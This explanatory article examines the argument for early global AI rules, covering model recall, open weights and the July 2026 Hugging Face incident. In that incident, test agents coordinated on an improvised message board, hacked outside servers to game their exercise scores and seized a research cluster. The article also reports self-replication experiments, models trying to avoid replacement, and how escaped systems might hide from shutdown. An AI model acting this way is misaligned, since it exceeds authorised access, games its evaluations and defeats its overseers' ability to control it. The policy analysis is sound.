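# The "genie out of the bottle" argument for early global rules on AI

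## What is the "genie out of the bottle" argument?

The "genie out of the bottle" argument holds that governments should agree on binding international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone has proved that the technology could be catastrophic. Proponents reason that the most capable AI systems may be impossible to withdraw once they are in use, that the damage could include human extinction, and that governments which wait for proof may get it too late to act. The name comes from a tale in the *One Thousand and One Nights* in which a fisherman breaks the seal on a jar and frees a jinni, who offers him a choice of how to die. Writers have applied the tale to learning machines since the 1940s. It resurfaced in 2023, when prominent researchers, heads of AI companies and some politicians began to speak publicly about extinction.

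### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Past some point, nobody can undo its deployment.
3. That point may come before the evidence of danger is decisive.
4. No state can prevent the catastrophe alone.
5. International law takes years to make.

Therefore governments must start making binding international rules now.

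"Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's best, including systems that nobody has built yet. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) adopts this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for its legal version of the argument. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would probably count as an existential catastrophe under this definition, even if humanity survived. The first premise is modest because it claims only that advanced AI "could" cause such a catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues believe that states already have a duty to regulate, but they concede that scientists do not agree on the probability, and add that most experts who give the warning do not claim the probability is high.

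Whether AI could end humanity, whether anyone could undo its deployment and how soon researchers will know are questions of fact, though hard to settle. The claim that no state can act alone involves both fact and law, because it depends on where companies can build and copy AI and how far a government's authority extends beyond its borders. How long treaties take is a question about legal procedure that can be studied through the historical record. Moving from these five premises to the conclusion requires a value judgment. Someone could accept all five and still reject the conclusion because they think a small chance of extinction does not justify giving up the medicines and wealth that AI may bring. Someone else could reject it because they expect any treaty to fail. The argument therefore also needs the premises that the possible loss is grave enough to justify some sacrifice now and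 that rules would reduce the danger. Druzin and colleagues base the first of these on the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm.

Suppose deployment becomes irreversible at date R, the evidence becomes decisive at date E, and a treaty takes L years to make and bring into force. Governments that wait for decisive evidence will have their rules at E + L, which is too late if E + L is later than R. Waiting therefore fails whenever the evidence comes after R, but it can also fail when the evidence comes before R. If proof arrived three years before R and the treaty took five years, the rules would be two years late. Showing that warning signs will probably precede disaster is therefore not enough to refute the argument, because they must precede it by more than L years. Anything that shortens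 L, such as drafting a treaty or training inspectors in advance, lets governments watch for longer before they commit themselves.

### Releasing a model and taking it back

In the simplest case, a company releases an AI model as a file containing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer controls or contracts, and users reach it over a network. Deployment means putting a system to use so that it can act on the world, including inside the company that built it, so a system can be deployed before the public has heard of it.

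Recall here means ending all use of a deployed system, including every copy. European law requires less. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* shows that lawmakers kept that wording when they amended the Act. A provider could therefore carry out a legal recall while many copies kept running. This hardly matters for a faulty toaster, because most of the harm stops when most of the toasters are returned, but it is crucial for a model that could do great harm from a single surviving copy.

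According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once its weights are released, and the safeguards on such models are relatively easy to remove. This supports the second premise for open-weight models. However, this evidence concerns misuse by people and does not show that any model now available for download could cause an existential catastrophe.

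Deployment might also become irreversible through loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This would apply to hosted models too. Official definitions differ on whether the loss must be hard to reverse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Under the EU definition, people might lose control and recover it within days. The report's definition includes difficulty of recovery, so anyone who adopts it has already assumed a good part of the second premise and has to show separately that such an event is possible.

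Many of the most serious warnings concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No such system is known to exist. The argument does not strictly require one, since a malicious user might do irreparable harm with a less capable system, but the claim that AI could cause human extinction depends heavily on superintelligence.

### The image, from Wiener to 2023

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used the genie image this way in a 1949 essay about machines that learn. He warned that every degree of independence we give such machines is a degree of possible defiance. In the excerpt that VICE reprinted, he wrote, "The genie in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle." The *New York Times* had asked for the essay, and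 Wiener rewrote it at the Sunday editor's request, but the paper never printed it. A scholar working on Karl Popper found it in the MIT archives in December 2012 (dusan, 2013, *Norbert Wiener*), so it can have had little influence on the debate in the six decades before then.

Wiener returned to the tale in print with *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular book of the 1950s, where he counted it among the simple truths of childhood that a djinnee found in a bottle "had better be left there". He likened the djinnee to a machine that can learn, which need not decide as we would have. A machine that cannot learn, he wrote, will carry out its instructions literally, with disastrous results. The danger he saw in his own day was that people would use machines to control other people, not that machines were about to seize power. He was also willing to call a large corporation a djinnee.

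Wiener's article in *Science* a decade later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), is closer to the present argument. He observed that a checkers program could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He worried that a machine may act so fast that its owners lack the information to intervene until the action is complete. His example was a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does not resist him and the off switch works, but he does not know in time that he should use it, which illustrates the third premise. Arthur Samuel of IBM made an early objection, which is quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*: "A machine is not a genie." Samuel had a point against the metaphor, since a genie has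 a will and a checkers program presumably has none, but Wiener's bottle factory example does not depend on the machine having a will.

Meanwhile the genie had become a common metaphor for nuclear energy. Wiener linked the two, advising readers to leave the djinnee in its bottle just after complaining about American pride in "know-how" since the atomic bomb. Official publicity in the 1950s was more hopeful. ANU's *The perfect genie* describes how President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, launched at the United Nations in December 1953, set nuclear technology between darkness and light. Walt Disney's children's book *Our Friend the Atom* retold the fisherman's story for the same purpose. It included the part the proverb leaves out, in which the fisherman tricks the genie back into the vessel and lets him out again only when he promises to be useful.

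In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, but no pause followed. The same year, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, issued a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In September Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues trace this sequence, and disclose that Druzin signed the Center's statement. The genie metaphor then appeared in newspapers. After the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England that November, Ahluwalia called for early and concerted global action in *Why the whole world needs to keep the AI genie bottled*. He argued that humanity would probably wake up to the danger too late, judging by its record on climate change,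 and he found the summit's declaration anodyne. His column contains most of the argument's premises, but the evidence he offers on timing is the median guess at a 2015 conference that general AI would exist by 2045.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The third premise is much older than the current alarm about AI. David Collingridge described the problem of controlling a new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early on, when control is possible, too little is known about the harm to justify it; by the time the harm is plain, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only as people build it into products, use it at scale and arrange their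 lives around it. More laboratory research cannot fully make up for this early ignorance.

The favourite illustration is the car. In *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI*, Chesterman (2025) notes that when a British Royal Commission examined the risks of cars in 1906, it ranked dust among the most serious. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and cities, jobs and habits have grown up around the car. Governments can still tax petrol or build railways, though. Citing Collingridge shows only that control is difficult at the late stage, whereas the genie argument depends on it being impossible, or so nearly impossible that the difference does not matter.

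Collingridge thought prediction was unreliable and advised decision-makers to choose technologies they could correct later, keep alternatives alive and avoid becoming dependent on any one system. He did not conclude that governments should legislate early against harms they could only guess at. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that writers cite the Collingridge dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. Collingridge admitted that flexibility has drawbacks. He also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones. AI fits his advice awkwardly. The leading hosted models depend on a few enormous data centres, the kind of concentrated investment he distrusted, but their developers can switch them off. Open-weight models give users the wide range of alternatives he would have liked, but nobody can revoke a model once it is released.

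Applied to AI, his remedy suggests measures such as the kill switch. Chesterman would make such measures mandatory if a path to general AI became clearer. He considered a precautionary ban excessive because general AI seemed far off, but parts of his article were written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and this judgement is now more dated than the rest. He is closer to the argument's supporters on the fourth premise, since he expects one country's ban to be ineffective without a treaty and a competent body to administer it.

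Collingridge's advice applies to rules as well as machines. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, but acting too early may entrench measures that do not work. Treaties are also hard to amend once many states have ratified them. Anyone concerned about irreversibility therefore has a reason to want early rules with a review date. The five premises do not by themselves favour permanent prohibitions over temporary ones.

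### One image, two conclusions

People who want no new rules at all also use the genie metaphor. They reason that if the genie cannot go back in the bottle, legislation is wasted effort. Barash (2023), in *We Don't Have to Rebottle the Nuclear Genie Just Because It Exists*, recalls a friend saying glumly after the film *Oppenheimer* that he disliked nuclear weapons, but what could anyone do, with the genie out of its bottle? The AI version of this argument is that capable models are already on computers all over the world, the methods are public, and a country that holds back will merely watch others go ahead.

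Barash answers that people have abandoned plenty of technologies without forgetting how they worked, and that nuclear weapons could go the same way "even though the memory of how to make them persists". This is a good reply to the claim that we cannot stop using a technology because we cannot unlearn it. But it applies only partly to AI, since Barash expects nuclear weapons to be abandoned because he thinks they are dangerous and essentially useless, and hardly anyone who pays for AI thinks it is useless.

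People who say "act before release" and people who say "it is already out" would disagree much less if each side specified what has left the bottle. Today's open-weight models are out, and a rule made next year will not recall the copies. The general know-how of training large models is out too, since it is in published papers and many thousands of engineers know it, and no treaty will change that. But a system that nobody has built has no weights to copy and no users to disconnect. The case for early rules is about such systems, so its supporters can accept that much of what people have already released is beyond control.

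Anyone who thinks rules are futile must therefore make the stronger claim that the know-how now in circulation makes dangerous systems inevitable whatever governments do. That would be plausible if anyone with the right papers and an ordinary computer could build them, but much less so if building them takes scarce chips, large data centres and years of work by identifiable companies, because governments can find these and forbid, license or inspect them. Supporters of early rules, in turn, need the step from know-how to finished system to remain long and expensive enough for a treaty to control, even as chips and training methods improve.

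## Can an AI model be taken back once it is released?

Ending all use of a model requires control of every copy of its weights. The forms of release differ mainly in how many people hold a copy and whether the developer knows who they are. The table lists them from most to least reversible.

| Form of release | Who can end its use | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer, or a government with power over it | Hours | The developer's own copy, and whatever rivals learned from the model's answers |
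| Weights shared with partners | Each partner, at the developer's request | As fast as the slowest partner | Any copy that a partner keeps or loses |
| Leaked or stolen weights | Whoever now has them | No limit | Copies in unknown or hostile hands |
| Openly published weights | Each user separately | Never completely | Copies all over the world |
| Published methods | Nobody | Never | The knowledge, for anyone with enough chips and data |

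### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 as a hosted model on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government directed the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available.

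The order came from the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered foreign nationals from everywhere and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The immediate cause, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in the conclusion, replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones.

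The government relented in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more coding requests that are harmless. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

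So a government can cut off users' access to a leading hosted model worldwide within hours. This counts against any version of the second premise that treats all deployment as irreversible. The conditions were favourable, though. Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with, the model had been out for three days, and the system did nothing to prevent the shutdown (whether a system acting without authorisation could do so is a separate question). This was also not a recall in the strict sense, because Anthropic kept the weights and deployed them again in July.

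The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American export rules cover the "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Calling that exchange a release is a considerable stretch, according to Harvard Law Review, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The export rules also exempt software already in wide circulation. They therefore apply most clearly when someone hands over weights that are still private, and may not apply at all once a developer has published the weights.

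Companies also withdraw hosted models for their own reasons, sometimes against their users' wishes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite renewed protests.

Even after a model is completely shut down, other models trained to imitate it can still be used. In this kind of training, called distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek, a Chinese company, copy its models' abilities in this way.

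### Shared, leaked and stolen weights

Some developers share a model's weights with vetted researchers but not with the public. *Background*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes this as one of several intermediate stages between closed and open. Licences can forbid recipients to pass the weights on, but such terms are hard to enforce. A developer that changes its mind has to ask every recipient to delete the weights and trust that they have done so.

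Sharing a model's weights only with researchers who apply for them is a weak safeguard, because one careless or disloyal recipient can leak them. Meta shared its language model LLaMA this way in early 2023, and by 8 March *The Verge* was reporting that it had "leaked online". That July Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leaked model was feeble by today's standards, so the episode is weak evidence of how much harm a leak can do, but a far more capable model could leak in the same way.

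Even a hosted model can be hard to take back, because it can be stolen. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of a *Financial Times* story from early December 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. At that level, a company can repel ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by the most capable states. The story relies on two unnamed sources. Anthropic accepts that it must invest more in defending against such states, and OpenAI says that it has many layers of protection.

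People who leak a model usually want it to spread, whereas a government that steals one has good reason to keep it private. Even if the theft produced only one extra copy, the developer could not switch it off and might not know it existed. The government could also run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to its public service.

### Publishing weights, and publishing methods

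NTIA's *Public Safety* says that once a developer has published a model's weights, the release "cannot feasibly be reversed", and that the same is true of all digital data on the internet. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete a file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI instead released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party can stop the distribution.

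The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agrees in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that nobody can roll back an open release, but points out that stopping downloads can slow the spread. A developer can also publish a safer replacement and hope that users move to it. People tend to run very large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where legal orders have more effect than on private machines, so a government might suppress most of the use of a large open model even though copies survived. That would help a good deal against a harm that grows with the number of users, such as fraud, but very little against one that a single determined group could cause.

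Users can remove or get around the safeguards that developers build into open models. If a content filter comes as separate software, a user can leave it out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is only slightly harder to undo. AISI says that a user can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples, and NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Removing harmful material from the data before training works better. AISI, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this to be over ten times more effective at resisting later tampering than defences added after training. But users can still supply the missing material. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, outsiders had trained it further on viral data.

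A published method is even harder to take back than a released model, because there is no file to delete. The remaining protection is the computing power needed to turn a method into a model, and figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggest that this requirement falls quickly. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. Yet it scored 133 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Published research probably explains only part of that reduction. Still, the case for early rules relies on know-how being hard to turn into a finished system, and for any fixed level of capability, this gets easier every year.

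### How much time does withdrawal buy?

Withdrawing a hosted model helps only briefly if an equally capable open model is about to appear. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed models were not significantly better than that day's highest-scoring open model.

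If an open model of similar ability arrives four months after a closed one, a government that permanently withdraws the closed model on launch day delays wide access by about four months. If it acts three months after launch, it gains only one. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and went offline on 12 June. Had the government never relented, an open equivalent would still have been on the internet by about the second week of October, assuming the average four-month lag.

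A four-month delay gives a bank time to repair a good deal of software, but it barely helps diplomats who need years to conclude a treaty, unless they have done most of the work beforehand.

The four-month estimate is uncertain, and most of the known errors make it too short. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of repeated statistical samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the estimate to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. The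 leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the best closed models may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

The lag also varies with the date and the task. Epoch AI's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

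AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on cyber skills, which are relevant to how dangerous a released model could be. The best open model tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer exercises, in which a model has to carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

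AISI also cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026. An early answer came from a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, then the most capable open model on these tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. An average lag across many tests may therefore be a poor guide to when open models will gain one unusually dangerous skill.

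The lag depends partly on closed models being on sale, because rivals can distil them. Competitors cannot learn much from a model that its developer never offers to the public, so early withdrawal might gain more time than the average lag implies. The calculation also assumes that someone will publish an equivalent model. So far a small number of companies, most of them Chinese, have kept doing so, and the lag would lengthen if they stopped.

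### When the switch costs too much to use

A government may have the power to switch a model off, but doing so may be too disruptive once people and businesses depend on it. This is the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma.

The Fable 5 episode hints at the pressures against recalling a released model. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a flaw it considered minor. The shutdown was commercially costly, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The US National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos (Financial Express, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*). When the government first eased the order, the beneficiaries were major American companies and government agencies. These pressures arose over a model that hardly anyone had had time to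 build on, while Anthropic's earlier models were still available as substitutes.

Companies depend more on a model when they build it into their own operations. Anthropic has announced that the Indian technology company TCS will provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that DXC, another technology company, will integrate it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Such customers expect notice before a model is retired, and Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, for at least a year, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If a single model were suddenly withdrawn, most of these customers could probably switch to a competitor after some reprogramming. But a serious emergency might require withdrawing every model above a certain level of capability, which would leave them no competitor to switch to. How disruptive that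 would be can only be inferred, because the suspension of a three-day-old product provides little evidence.

Withdrawing a hosted model gives the companies that used it a reason to move to an open-weight one. AISI lists among the attractions of open-weight models that providers cannot change or discontinue them. Critics of the Fable 5 order complained that it gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up. A government that frequently withdrew hosted models could end up with fewer people using models it can withdraw.

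Dependence on an AI system, unlike the release of its weights, builds up gradually, and people can limit it in advance. A hospital that regularly practises working without its AI system keeps the option of turning it off. This practice costs money, and competition gives firms little reason to spend it.

### The case for openness

Many users want open weights because the developer loses control of the model. They can run it on their own machines, keep confidential data away from the developer and adapt it to their own needs. Researchers outside the large companies can study its inner workings, which they cannot do through a chat window. AISI says some of its own safety research needs access to weights. NTIA adds that outside auditors need weights for most useful testing, and that open models let firms build cyber defences without sending sensitive data to another company.

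Defenders also sometimes need models without strict safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company's investigators tried to use advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards wrongly classified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Several signatories sell chips or computing services to people who run open models, and Anthropic, which did not sign, sells closed models.

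Openness also spreads power. In June 2026, a letter from one government cut off users in every country from the model they were paying for. People who worry about a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI can reasonably see a model that nobody can recall as a safeguard.

Defenders of open release add that irreversibility is not itself a harm. Nobody can recall a published textbook either, and its benefits are as permanent as its dangers. They are right, so supporters of early rules have to show that a particular kind of release would be dangerous as well as permanent. NTIA accordingly proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open models already available.

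NTIA acknowledged that proof of a danger serious enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after a model's release. Comparing each new model with those already in circulation creates another problem, because every release raises the level of risk against which the next is judged. NTIA said that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. But a regulator who considers only the risk each model adds could still approve ten in a row, even if the tenth was far more dangerous than anything the regulator would have accepted at the start.

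## Could an AI system that escaped human control be stopped?

When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, it controlled the computers that ran the model, and the model did nothing to interfere. A developer that lost control of a system might have neither advantage. The system could act to prevent its shutdown and might get copies running on machines the developer could not reach. In some experiments, under particular conditions that researchers set up, models have tried to avoid being replaced or to copy themselves elsewhere. Whether such an attempt could succeed for long depends on what resources an escaped system would need and who could withhold them.

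### What an escaped system would need

To keep running, an escaped system would need its weights, computers to run them on, a way to pay for those computers or break into them, and a way to go unnoticed.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally cannot read its own weights, so to copy itself it has to use other software to find the file that contains them and move it. The developer can guard a hosted model's weights, but an open-weight model with internet access can download its own. The paper also explores whether a model can write out instructions for training its own offspring, but most of its experiments use models with at most 1.2 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), while commercial models have billions.

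Computing power is the easiest thing for outsiders to deny an escaped system. The owner of a machine can wipe it, a cloud company can close an account, and an electricity supplier can cut the power. If the system rented machines with money it had earned or stolen, banks could freeze the payments. If it used other people's machines without permission, it would lose them when the owners noticed.

All these measures require someone to know which machine, account or payment to stop, so their success depends heavily on whether the system can hide. A human accomplice would make hiding much easier. For example, a company can rent a data centre under a legitimate name. A government that wanted to keep the system running could also refuse to switch it off.

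### Why unplugging it may not work

Unplugging a dangerous AI could mean shutting down machines in many places, though people who propose it often picture a single computer. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue system could quickly copy itself to every server it had access to. The main obstacle, more than the number of buildings, is that hidden copies would run on machines belonging to many different owners, who might not know about them, in countries whose governments might not help. By contrast, the order to suspend Fable 5 took effect everywhere because one company could carry it out.

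If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each hidden copy, and finding one tells them nothing about the others, they have a 37% chance of finding all of 100 copies and less than a 1% chance of finding all of 500. A single missed copy could start the process again. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, however, because identical copies leave similar traces, and one captured machine can show investigators what to look for on the rest. Those clues would be less useful against a system that could change its methods from one machine to the next.

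Governments may not need to find every copy of an escaped system. A few copies on hijacked office computers could be a nuisance for years without threatening anyone's survival, if the owners disconnect the machines whenever the system does anything conspicuous. As with open-weight models, though, even one remaining copy would be dangerous if it could help someone make a weapon.

### Tests of self-replication

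Over two years, the success rate of the best models on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60%. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, covers the component tasks of replication, such as obtaining computing power, and uses simulated cloud providers and payment companies where possible. A model that cannot do these tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but AISI does not claim that a model that can do them all could replicate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that these abilities are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". The report found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, though that was before the events of July 2026.

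*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that combined the steps. The researchers connected models to software that let them run commands, then instructed each one to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one chip, succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 such attempts and refused another 77 times. Closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install the larger Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4 did this in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%.

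The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes there were working copies in the United States, Finland and India, each made by the one before. The researchers then ended the trial.

The targets were easy, with one deliberate flaw each and no defences. The researchers had told the agents to attack them, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. The experiment is good evidence that current models can copy themselves when told to, but weak evidence that the copies would last.

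Whether the copies spread would depend on how fast defenders removed them. If a copy makes *k* attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *kp* successors on average. As with an infection, the population tends to grow if *kp* is above one and die out if it is below. At Qwen3.6-27B's one-in-three success rate, four attempts per copy would be enough for growth. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell to 6% by the third machine in a chain, and at that rate each copy would need 17 attempts. Most real machines are presumably better defended than these targets, so *p* would be lower, perhaps much lower. But the internet has plenty of machines to try, and *p* rose steeply from one generation of models to the next.

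Two leading developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. Some of the 898 exercises were apparently impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

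Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Judging by their logged reasoning, the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the exercises were scored, so that they could cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code, but none of this improved their scores.

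Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about unusual internal activity. Staff linked this activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the day after.

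OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this claim with the benefit of hindsight.

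The attack ended in stages. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster before staff began stopping the tests. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down the family of models chiefly responsible and locked away their weights. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since identified, so even a developer looking for its own model on its own computers did not find every running version at once.

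About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that applied only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered this one.

Large numbers of agents acted outside their test environment without authorisation for days before OpenAI knew. They planted programs on other companies' machines, but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping the tests. OpenAI's report does not describe any model copying its own weights out of the company, though it does not expressly rule this out, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access.

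OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. This probably was one under the EU's broad definition, but it was not one under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control and took it within about a day of the alert.

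### Measures of last resort

If hidden copies of an AI system spread beyond its developer's reach, a government might consider global measures. Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three. A nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground would create a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, damaging electronics over a wide area. A global internet shutdown would stop copies from communicating and spreading. Specialised "tool AI" would fight the rogue system directly.

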